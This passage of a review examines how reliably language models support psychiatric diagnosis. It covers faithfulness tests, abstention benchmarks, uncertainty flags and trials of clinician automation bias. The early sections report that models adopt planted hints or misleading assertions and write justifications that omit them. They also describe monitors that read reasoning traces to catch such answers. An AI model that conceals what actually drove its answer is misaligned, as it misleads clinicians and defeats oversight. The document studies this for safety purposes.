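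The test goes back to a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

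In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models acknowledged a planted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in MAGI's tests, did so about 39 percent of the time.

A model can mention a cue that did not influence its answer. In its grading instructions for clinical questions, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes a cue that shaped the answer from one that the model noted only at the end, to check a conclusion it had already reached on clinical grounds.

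Zaman and Srivastava caution that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a trace may omit the cue and still describe other reasoning that contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues accept this caution but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

### Planted cues in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on 100 medical exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Turpin's pattern of answer positions had almost no effect on these newer models, but when a plain hint named a wrong option, they chose it 74 to 85 percent of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The study counted mentions with a keyword search, which may have missed subtle ones.

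When a model follows a hint that claims to give the correct answer, the problem is that a reader of its justification would not know the hint had played any part. Following the hint is unsurprising in a model trained to follow instructions, and a clinician would also take a colleague's diagnosis seriously.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence, one that only asserted that a wrong option was correct and one that gave invented clinical evidence for it. The study tested GPT-5.4 and two open models, the large gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller R1-14B.

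| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Final response omitted the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Final response omitted the invented evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |

The first two rows cover 8,627 questions, and the last two cover a subset of 1,153. The bare assertion changed more answers than the invented evidence did, and the models mentioned it less often. Among responses that did not mention the assertion, 61 to 88 percent gave the wrong option it named. Together, these rates mean that more than half of each model's responses to the assertion gave the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the assertion.

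A bare assertion from an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while one from the patient raised it by only 4. If psychiatric systems behave similarly, an old diagnosis in a doctor's letter would influence them far more than a patient's objection to it.

The traces were much more informative than the final responses. In the two open models, only 2 to 19 percent of traces omitted the misleading sentence. Linzmayer and Elhadad then had a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for answers influenced by something other than the clinical evidence. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of normal answers, it caught 78 percent of the corrupted ones when it read gpt-oss-120b's traces, but at most 32 percent when it read any model's final responses. Both figures are probably too high because GPT-4.1 mini's instructions described warning signs found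 in the same data.

Companies with the most advanced models generally withhold the full trace, so a clinic that uses one of these models may have only less informative text. In September 2026, OpenAI also reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a decline in monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect problems by reading a model's reasoning.

A cue can influence a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from R1-14B, cut each off at various points, and had the model continue on the same question without the cue. When the original cue was invented evidence, the model became more likely than not to choose the wrong option about a third of the way through the typical trace. When it was a bare assertion, this happened about 70 percent of the way through. The early part of a trace may therefore look sound even when the conclusion doesn't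 come from it, though models may also commit to an answer late when there is no cue.

### Changing the evidence and watching the diagnosis

A tester can check the trace by altering the evidence and measuring how the diagnosis changes. Afolabi and colleagues had each model copy an exact phrase from the question to support each step of its reasoning. They then removed one phrase at a time and asked again, and the answer changed for only about 10 percent of the steps.

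This result is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. A patient with seven depressive symptoms still qualifies for the diagnosis after losing any one of them, so a correct diagnosis should often survive the removal of a quotation. Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing a quotation corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made correct ones wrong. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

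A more sensitive test measures how strongly the model prefers a diagnosis, which can change even when the final answer does not. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, did this with five small open models and 900 cases from three collections, mostly about physical illness. They divided each case into six or eight findings and tested every combination of them. For each combination T, they calculated the margin of a diagnosis d:

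v(T) = score of d − score of its closest competitor

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Liao and colleagues then calculated how much a group of findings changes the margin beyond the effects of its members. For two findings, a and b, this interaction is:

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

For example, suppose the margin for depression is 0 with no findings, 1 with low mood, 0.5 with poor sleep and 3 with both. The interaction is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, so the two findings together raise the margin by 1.5 more than the sum of their separate effects.

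A large interaction can be appropriate, since evidence for one disease should reduce support for another. Conflict between diagnoses accounted for roughly half of the total interaction strength in each collection, and most of the rest was plausible support. The models ranked differently on accuracy than on how much they relied on appropriate evidence.

Five medically trained reviewers judged 130 of the strongest interactions in one collection, DDXPlus, and found 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions came from a group of 20 in which a negative finding had increased support for a diagnosis. In one, the absence of recent travel increased support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Liao and colleagues deliberately included suspicious interactions in the sample, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how common such errors are.

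Testing one finding at a time would have detected none of the 11, and testing pairs would have detected four. The comparison favors the larger search because the 11 came from a search of groups of up to three findings, but it shows that changing one finding at a time can miss errors.

Liao and colleagues also removed suspicious findings from selected cases to see whether the diagnosis depended on them. In a case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, deleting the family history of the disease greatly reduced two models' preference for the correct diagnosis and changed one model's first choice. Family history is relevant, but these models seem to have relied heavily on the disease's name appearing in the case. In a hernia case, deleting irrelevant skin findings did not change the diagnosis.

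The weakness with negative findings would matter in psychiatry, where exclusion criteria often depend on them. If a tester deletes a patient's denial of past mania, the system should rate major depressive disorder less strongly relative to bipolar disorder. Deleting the denial only leaves the history unknown, so a second test should replace the denial with a description of a manic episode, which should rule out major depressive disorder.

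### Symptoms alongside signs of coping

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) found signs that a model discounts symptoms when a patient seems to be coping. The study tested five models on interviews with 555 people about stressful experiences. The interviewers did not ask directly about symptoms, and the reference diagnoses came from separate structured interviews (SCID).

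GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest accuracy for anxiety disorders (72 percent), depression (86 percent) and PTSD (81 percent). A program that always answered "no" would have scored about 73, 85 and 77 percent.

The model wrote a short rationale before each answer. Zhu and colleagues counted words related to symptoms, impairment and protective context, which includes coping, social support and preserved functioning. The table compares the average counts for people whose disorder the model found with those for people whose disorder it missed.

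| Words in the rationale | Disorder found | Disorder missed | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety: symptoms | 3.52 | 4.20 | Yes |
| Anxiety: protective context | 0.74 | 1.28 | Yes |
| PTSD: symptoms | 4.67 | 6.34 | Yes |
| PTSD: protective context | 1.00 | 1.17 | No |
| Depression: impairment | 0.57 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Depression: protective context | 0.78 | 1.33 | No |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often recognized symptoms but gave them less weight when the person was coping or had support. If so, the model misapplied DSM-5, under which someone who goes to work every day can still qualify for a diagnosis such as depression because of their distress.

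However, the word counts cannot establish that the model recognized the symptoms. One printed rationale reads "no clear reports of persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness, or functional impairment". Low mood, anhedonia (loss of pleasure) and hopelessness are all listed as symptom words, and Zhu and colleagues describe no step that removes negated ones. A rationale in which many symptoms are negated could therefore get a high symptom count. This would also explain why more symptom words made a positive answer less likely for all three disorders.

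The finding about protective context is more believable, because these words were associated with negative answers on every task. Some of this association is reasonable, since people whose rationales contained more of these words were also somewhat less likely to have a SCID diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues caution that the rationales may not reflect the model's calculations. A direct test would add a sentence such as "I still see my friends every week" to an otherwise unchanged interview and check whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

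### Irrelevant details and hospitalization risk

In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) created 50 synthetic patients with 15 relevant characteristics, such as diagnosis, sleep and depression score, and asked four models to rate each patient's risk of hospitalization. They then added supposedly irrelevant details, such as eye color or a liking for chocolate, five at a time up to 50. They used four styles of instruction and ran each test five times, which produced 44,000 ratings.

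Instability was the absolute difference between a patient's average rating with the added details and the average without them. The abstract reports a significant increase for all models and instructions, but in the detailed results, instability rose significantly as details accumulated in only 10 of the 16 combinations of model and instruction, or 8 with the study's own correction for multiple tests. The increase was significant for GPT-4o mini under all four instructions and for Gemini 2.5 Flash under only one.

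The largest change in ratings came when the first five details were added, which Panda and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models are particularly sensitive to the first irrelevant information. Part of this change would occur even if the models ignored the details, because ratings vary between runs and an absolute difference counts every variation as instability. A second set of ratings without added details would show how large this effect is. Some of the details, including exercise and relationship status, may also be relevant to psychiatric risk.

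The models' responses also included how many points each characteristic contributed to the rating. In some, having a driver's license added 0.5 points, being bilingual subtracted 0.5 and picking up litter subtracted 0.1, each with a clinical-sounding reason. Panda and colleagues could not verify that these contributions were real. A tester could remove the driver's license from the profile, and if the rating does not fall by 0.5, the stated contribution is unfaithful.

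### When checking the evidence is enough

One could reply that clinicians do not need a faithful trace, because they can check the quotations and rules without one. A mathematical proof is valid even if its author guessed the result first. Similarly, evidence that meets every criterion justifies a diagnosis, whatever led the model to propose it.

For an individual patient, this is a good reply if the clinician checks every criterion and searches the full transcript for contradicting statements. If a referral letter has steered the model toward depression, it can quote the patient accurately and still leave out everything that points to another diagnosis. The reply is weaker for criteria that require judgment, such as "clinically significant" distress, because the clinician has less to check the model's conclusion against.

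Checking individual diagnoses is also a poor way to predict errors on new patients. Suppose a system always adopts the referral diagnosis, and the referral is right for 85 of 100 patients. A clinician who reviews some of those 85 records will find sound justifications and may expect the system to do well whenever the symptoms are clear. But the system will misdiagnose the 15 patients whose referral is wrong, who most need an independent assessment. A faithful trace would show that the system depends on the referral.

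Bias between groups is also hard to detect from individual records. A system might count borderline distress as significant more often for women than for men, yet each decision could look defensible on its own. Differences in accuracy between groups can also mislead. In Zhu and colleagues' study, all five models were more accurate on depression for men than for women. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, was 91 percent accurate for men and 82 percent for women. If fewer of the men were depressed, a model that usually answers "no" would be more accurate for men even if it treated both groups the same way. A better test is to change only the patient's stated sex in each record and compare the diagnoses.

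Behavioral tests can therefore detect both problems without a faithful trace, but only for factors that someone thinks to vary. Panda and colleagues had to choose their 50 details in advance. A faithful trace could alert a clinician to an influence nobody thought to test.

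## Flagging uncertainty for the clinician

A system that can't settle a diagnosis should pass its doubt to the clinician in a form they can act on. "Low confidence" by itself is little help, because the clinician doesn't know whether to ask the patient another question or distrust the software. Doubt has at least five sources, and each calls for a different flag:

| Source of doubt | Example | What a useful flag contains |
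|---|---|---|
| Question not asked | Nobody asked about past mania | The missing question, and the diagnosis that depends on it |
| Ambiguous or contradictory answer | A patient denies drinking, then mentions a nightly bottle of wine | Both statements, with their positions in the transcript |
| Borderline severity | Low mood "most days, I guess" | The patient's words beside the manual's threshold |
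| Competing disorders | Depression and delusions, with no dates for either | Both diagnoses, and the fact that would separate them |
| The model itself | A type of patient on whom the model often fails | The known weakness, and a request for an independent assessment |

Asking the patient another question can usually fill a gap or clear up a contradiction, but it may not settle a borderline case, which the clinician has to judge.

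More information from the patient cannot remove doubt about the model itself. For example, Zhu and colleagues found signs that models discount symptoms when a patient also describes coping well. A clinic using such a model could attach a warning to every negative result for these patients, however confident its output appears.

### A rule with three values

A system can flag missing evidence without any confidence score if it marks each criterion as met, not met or unknown. Let m be the number of depression symptoms met and u the number unknown. The true count lies between m and m + u, so the five-symptom rule has three possible results:

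- **Met** if m is at least 5.
- **Not met** if m + u is less than 5.
- **Undecided** in all other cases.

Suppose a patient has low mood, insomnia, fatigue and excessive guilt. The patient clearly denies loss of interest, appetite changes and agitation or slowing, and the interviewer noted no sign of agitation or slowing. Nobody asked about concentration or thoughts of death. The count is between four and six, so it is unclear whether the patient has the five symptoms required. The trace can list the two questions to ask, and a yes to either one would be enough to reach five.

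Three of the four possible pairs of answers would reach the threshold, but the pairs are not equally likely, so this doesn't mean the chance of depression is 75 percent. The rule identifies the missing answers but doesn't estimate them.

It also shows which gaps don't matter to the count:

| Symptoms met | Unknown | Possible count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6–8 | Met, whatever the answers |
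| 4 | 2 | 4–6 | Undecided |
| 2 | 2 | 2–4 | Not met, whatever the answers |

A clinician should still ask about thoughts of death in all three cases, because the answer matters for the patient's safety even when it can't change the count.

The requirement for a core symptom works the same way. If a patient has five of the other symptoms, denies low mood and was never asked about loss of interest, the count is high enough, but the diagnosis depends on the answer to the missing question.

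The system rules out a diagnosis if any criterion is not met, confirms it if all are met, and otherwise leaves it undecided. A patient who meets criteria A to D but was never asked about mania would get an undecided result and a flag identifying the missing question. Kim and Wang's Datalog program would treat the missing answer as a denial of mania.

The rule works only if the system detects when evidence is missing or unclear. If a model marks sleep as "met" based on a vague remark, the error enters the count and no flag appears. EviDial's sufficiency tests and the "not assessable" ratings in the AMDP study both showed that current models often make this mistake.

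### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. The answer is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

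Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 diagnoses with 90 percent confidence, and 75 percent of them are right. It gives another 40 with 60 percent confidence, and 60 percent of those are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, all of it from the 90 percent group, which a clinician would be least inclined to check.

Studies have found both overconfidence and underconfidence in language models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on a range of general tasks and found that, on average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found underconfidence overall. In most of its conditions, the model was right every time but stated an average confidence between 75 and 85 percent.

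The exception in the medical study is the important result for psychiatry. When a case combined signs of moderate Alzheimer-type decline with conflicting signs of depression, the model was right in only four of nine trials, yet its confidence averaged 72.8 percent. It was slightly less confident when wrong (70 percent) than when right (about 76 percent).

Nine trials are too few to estimate an error rate. Still, the model's confidence in these cases was so close to its usual level that a cutoff low enough to leave most correct answers unflagged would probably not have flagged these cases either. A developer who checked only overall calibration would have concluded that the model was too cautious.

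A program can also calculate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible label. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), a study of how mentions of brain imaging affect models' predictions, did this for depression. The average probability of depression rose across its three versions of the input in both people with depression and the control group, so at least part of the added confidence was unrelated to whether the person was depressed.

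*MentalBench* showed that models often fail to distinguish cases where one disorder remains possible from cases where two do. Instructing a model to choose exactly one diagnosis helps, but a clinician can't give that instruction without already knowing how many disorders the patient has.

A safer design would store pairs of disorders that people commonly confuse and check each pair automatically. For example, models in that study often missed persistent depressive disorder, which differs from major depression partly in how long it lasts. When the system proposes major depression, it could flag any record that doesn't establish when the low mood began.

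### Agreement between runs and between models

Giving a model the same transcript several times can also reveal uncertainty. If it diagnoses depression in six runs out of ten and bipolar disorder in four, the clinician has good reason to look more closely. Agreement in all ten runs is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because a model that misreads "every few days" as "most days" may do so every time.

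Comparing models can expose errors specific to one of them, but their judgments may not be independent, as EviDial's panel of judges showed. Shared instructions can also produce agreement. If a developer tells every model in a panel to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent, they may all agree that a patient is well when the interviewer never asked about those symptoms.

Disagreement between runs or models is therefore more informative than agreement. A useful flag would show which criterion they disagreed on, because the clinician can't tell what to check from "7 of 10 runs agree" alone.

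### Coverage and the error rate

A developer can turn any of these signals into a rule by setting a cutoff, below which the system abstains and leaves the diagnosis to the clinician. Two figures describe the result:

- **Coverage** = cases answered / all cases
- **Error rate among answered cases** = wrong answers / cases answered

Suppose a system reads 100 transcripts and would get 20 diagnoses wrong if it answered them all. The table shows what might happen at different cutoffs:

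| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| 70% | 80 | 10 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 3 | 50% | 6% |

The strictest cutoff prevents 17 wrong diagnoses but also withholds 33 correct ones, so clinicians have to assess those 50 patients without a proposed diagnosis. This may be worthwhile for a clinic with enough staff. If the confidence score were useless, abstaining would remove cases at random, and the error rate would stay near 20 percent at every cutoff.

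Developers should choose the cutoff on one set of patients and test it on another, because a cutoff usually does worse on new patients than on those used to choose it. The test set also has to be large. If a model makes three errors in 50 answers, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 percent.

### Safe-Psych: diagnose, clarify or abstain

The most direct test of whether models recognize missing psychiatric evidence is Safe-Psych, a benchmark from July 2026. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built it from 1,048 anonymized notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, which they translated into English. Each note has up to five sections, which the model receives in this order:

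1. presenting symptoms
2. psychiatric history
3. psychiatric examination
4. psychological examination, often with test scores
5. other relevant diagnoses, such as epilepsy or a stroke

Two psychiatrists read each full note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis under the ICD-10, an earlier edition of the World Health Organization's classification. If it did, they marked the earliest section at which the evidence was sufficient. They did not use the hospital's diagnosis, because the treating clinicians might have relied on information missing from the note.

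For 90.4 percent of notes, the two psychiatrists agreed on whether the evidence was sufficient (kappa = 0.593). Both judged it sufficient in 81 percent of notes and insufficient in 9 percent, and a senior psychiatrist settled the rest.

At each stage, a model can diagnose, ask for clarification or abstain. A diagnosis ends the case, while asking for clarification brings the next section. The correct approach is to keep asking until there is enough evidence to diagnose, and to abstain if the evidence is still insufficient at the end.

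Presacan and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sizes of Gemma 3, Mistral 3.1 24B, Qwen 3 32B, and two medical models, MedGemma 27B and Med42 8B. In one test, the models read the whole note at once, with instructions to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Most still diagnosed more than 60 percent of the insufficient cases. The researchers ran this test five times for four of the models, with these average results:

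| Model | Diagnosed despite insufficient evidence | Abstained despite sufficient evidence | Correct ICD-10 category when it diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 14% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69% | 21% | 48% |
| Med42 8B | 92% | 5% | 41% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24% | 58% | 54% |

Mistral withheld a diagnosis in most of the cases that had enough evidence, although it looks safest in the first column. Based on these rates, GPT-5.4's coverage was about 83 percent and Mistral's was below 50 percent. Despite its lower coverage, Mistral was no more accurate than GPT-5.4 on the cases it answered. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if GPT-5.4 abstained more often.

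Clinicians would also find GPT-5.4's abstentions hard to interpret. Most notes contained enough evidence, so fewer than a third of its abstentions would have been on notes with too little.

The staged test shows when models commit to a diagnosis. Without instructions about clarifying or abstaining, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked for more information at the first stage in over half of the cases that required it. GPT-5.4 did so in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than 10 percent. The vast majority of diagnoses made without such instructions were premature. Telling the models that they could clarify or abstain made diagnoses more timely but left many patients with no diagnosis.

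The premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time. However, the model diagnosed early partly because the prompt told it at every stage to "provide a psychiatric diagnosis", although the prompt also mentioned that more information might arrive.

The scoring is also strict. GPT-5.4 classified all the responses, using rules that counted "provisional diagnosis of X" as a diagnosis unless the response also asked for specific information, such as the duration of symptoms. Clinicians often write provisional diagnoses without meaning that the assessment is over. These objections apply less to the full-note test, in which the models were explicitly allowed to abstain and usually didn't.

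Neither medical training nor longer reasoning solved the problem. The two medical models often diagnosed insufficient cases and were among the least accurate. In the staged test, giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a small reasoning budget lowered its rate of diagnosing insufficient cases from 24.2 to 18.9 percent, but a much larger budget raised it back to 23.2 percent. With the larger budget, Gemini also abstained in about 71 percent of sufficient cases.

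Safe-Psych's notes came from one hospital, and about 77 percent of the patients were women. The researchers selected the longest of some 6,000 candidate notes, so ordinary notes probably lack necessary evidence more often. The psychiatrists had read each note to the end before marking the earliest section with enough evidence for a diagnosis, which may have led them to mark it too early. If so, the models' diagnoses were more premature than reported.

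The psychiatrists' disagreements could supply another flag. When at least one diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did so 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for unspecified acute and transient psychotic disorder. A system that proposes the psychotic disorder could warn that experts reading the same notes often disagree about it.

### Withholding a diagnosis after real interviews

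PsyCIDRA, whose report lists the evidence before the diagnosis, was better than a simpler prompt at withholding a diagnosis when the interview did not support one. Mohammadi and colleagues tested both on 101 interviews with adult volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists read the transcripts and decided that 58 did not support a diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's diagnostic agent withheld a diagnosis in 39 of those 58 cases, compared with 27 for the simpler prompt. It withheld a diagnosis in only one of the 43 cases where the psychologists had proposed one.

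The system still proposed a disorder in 19 cases where the psychologists did not. The psychologists saw only what its interviewer had asked, so they could not tell whether a better question would have produced enough evidence.

In this study, an empty diagnosis field can mean either that the interview did not contain enough evidence or that the person's symptoms did not meet the criteria for a disorder. A clinician would continue the assessment in the first case and might reasonably stop in the second, so the report should state which one applies. The three-valued rule distinguishes them automatically, labeling the first "undecided" and the second "not met".

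In *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care*, an October interview, Correll (2026) described a similar safeguard in Comentra, a commercial decision support system. When information is missing, Comentra may not make a recommendation. It instead generates questions to fill the gap, such as whether the patient has a history of mania. Correll is chief medical officer of the company developing Comentra, and he gave no figures on how often it withholds a recommendation or whether it does so in the right cases.

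### An autism aid that can return no result

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized a psychiatric aid that gives neither a positive nor a negative result for many patients. Cognoa's Canvas Dx, which is not a language model, helps clinicians assess autism in children aged 18 to 72 months. It turns information from caregivers and healthcare providers into a single number and compares this with two thresholds. According to Innolitics, which publishes copies and summaries of FDA device files, a number above the upper threshold means "positive", one below the lower threshold means "negative", and the remaining cases get "No Result". By a later clearance in 2025, the third output was "Indeterminate".

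The main trial included 425 children at 14 sites in six states, according to CHOC, a California children's hospital. CHOC's head of neurology was also Cognoa's chief medical officer. A caregiver or pediatrician had raised concerns about each child's development. Autism specialists made the reference diagnoses.

| Output | Children | Correct | Share correct (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
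| Positive | 78 | 63 | 80.8% (70.3–88.8%) |
| Negative | 57 | 56 | 98.2% (90.6–100.0%) |
| No result | 290 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Coverage was 31.8 percent (135 of 425 cases), and 16 of the 135 answers (11.9 percent) were wrong. The positive and negative predictive values exceeded the trial's targets of 65 and 85 percent, respectively. A negative result was very reliable, but only 57 families received one.

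Harvard Health's *FDA approves new autism diagnostic aid* reports that most of the children who received no result had developmental delays that were harder to classify, including autism and other conditions. Giving no result is appropriate for these children, but they are also the children doctors most need help diagnosing.

The error rate might also be higher in ordinary practice. South Carolina Blues' *Digital health technologies diagnostic applications*, an insurer's review, criticizes the published study because specialists completed the clinician's questionnaire, although Cognoa intends the device for primary care doctors. A less experienced doctor might enter less accurate answers.

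"No Result" doesn't identify the source of doubt, either. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, says this output means there was insufficient information. But a child whose caregiver and doctor answered every question could apparently still fall between the thresholds. More answers might help when information is missing, but a child with a complete, borderline record needs a specialist.

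### Flags that fire too often

A system can also flag so many records that the flags stop being useful. In Yang and Ha (2026), in *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, automated rules checked 139 summaries of Korean counseling sessions written by a language model, and 127 of them (91.4 percent) raised at least one flag. The most common flags, along with the one for omitted suicide risk, were:

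| Flag | Summaries |
|---|---|
| Medicalized wording, such as "patient" or "treatment" | 54.7% |
| Clinical or risk terms found in neither the transcript nor the reference summary | 41.0% |
| Wording that implies a definite diagnosis | 31.7% |
| Summary less than half as long as the reference | 24.5% |
| Omitted words about trauma or violence | 15.1% |
| Omitted words about self-harm or suicide | 5.8% |

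The 91 percent figure is not an error rate, because the rules mostly searched for keywords. Yang and Ha stress that a flag marks a summary for review and does not confirm a mistake. Nobody checked how many flags were false, and many of the medicalized terms would be normal in a psychiatric clinic.

Much of the total comes from the number of rules. If each of the 11 rules had fired independently at its reported rate, about 93 percent of summaries would have received at least one flag. False flags would also add up in a depression record, which contains 13 judgments, for nine symptoms and criteria B to E. If the system needlessly flagged each judgment 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 75 percent of records would have at least one false flag.

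A flag barely helps the clinician choose what to read first when nearly every summary has one, as 127 of the 139 did. Eight summaries may have omitted self-harm or suicide, and a clinician reading all the flagged summaries would find only about one of those eight in every 16 read. People who see many false warnings may also start to dismiss them.

It is better to handle flags according to their consequences than to raise the cutoff for all of them. A higher cutoff would produce fewer flags but might hide the eight most urgent cases. Yang and Ha's proposed workflow requires immediate clinician review for a possible omission of suicide risk, while medicalized wording can be corrected during ordinary editing.

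A diagnostic system could apply the same idea with the three-valued rule. It would put possible suicide risk at the top of the record, followed by the unknown answers that could change the diagnosis. It would give no warning about the symptom count for a patient with six clear symptoms and two unknown ones, but would raise a single flag with two questions for a patient with four clear symptoms and two unknown ones. Clinicians should also review a random sample of unflagged records to learn which errors the flags miss.

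## Clinician review and automation bias

Clinicians review proposed diagnoses to catch errors that the system's own checks missed. How well this works depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, for example by accepting a diagnosis of major depression for a patient whose file describes a manic episode. In an omission error, the clinician fails to do something, such as ask about mania, because the system did not prompt it. Most experiments measure commission errors, because a researcher can produce them by planting a wrong recommendation.

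### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

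Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent in both groups did, according to a research summary in NEJM Clinician. Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

| Score | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
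| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The second row is a score that includes partial credit, not simply the share of correct diagnoses. MedPath's copy of the trial's registration lists 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one.

The averages also include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians who received errors would have scored about 28 points lower on reasoning in the other three.

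The trial had no group without AI, so it compares wrong advice with right advice. Physicians who recognized and ignored every planted error would still have had less help than those in the other group. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from missing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) does include clinicians working alone. When the AI was wrong, clinicians were correct 63 percent of the time without its advice and 53 percent of the time with it. This is better evidence that wrong advice does harm, though the harm is smaller than the Pakistani trial might suggest.

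Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct; 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the shares were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

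### A nudge to check the advice

The researcher who led the Pakistani trial then tested a way to make physicians more selective. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a nudge, a prompt meant to influence people's behavior without limiting their choices. It had two parts:

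- **A general cue** stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know how often to expect mistakes.
- **A cue for each case** showed an accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green-style traffic light. Both came from the average rating of three language models from different families.

The physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be very small.

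The trial tested both parts together, so it does not show which one worked. A general warning may help by itself. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias, but the participants were 175 university students pretending to be clinicians.

The traffic light reminds physicians to be careful and also gives them the opinion of three other models. This should help them catch an error that a researcher has planted in one model's answer. But it may mislead them when all the models share an error, because the wrong diagnosis will then get a good rating, which gives physicians another reason to accept it.

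### Seeing the answer first

Whether clinicians see an AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis may also matter. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs each. An AI model suggested a diagnosis for each photograph and was right about 79 percent of the time. Some physicians made their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. The others saw the suggestion first and later reconsidered the case with the suggestion hidden.

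The physicians also saw one of four kinds of support: the prediction with a confidence figure, a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. Xu and colleagues called physicians "deferential" if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Showing the suggestion first generally increased the share of deferential physicians. The increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points.

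Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department. In it, the lead author says that written explanations produced "particularly strong" deference when they came first.

The result is a good reason for caution, but it is fragile. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and support, with about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ by order.

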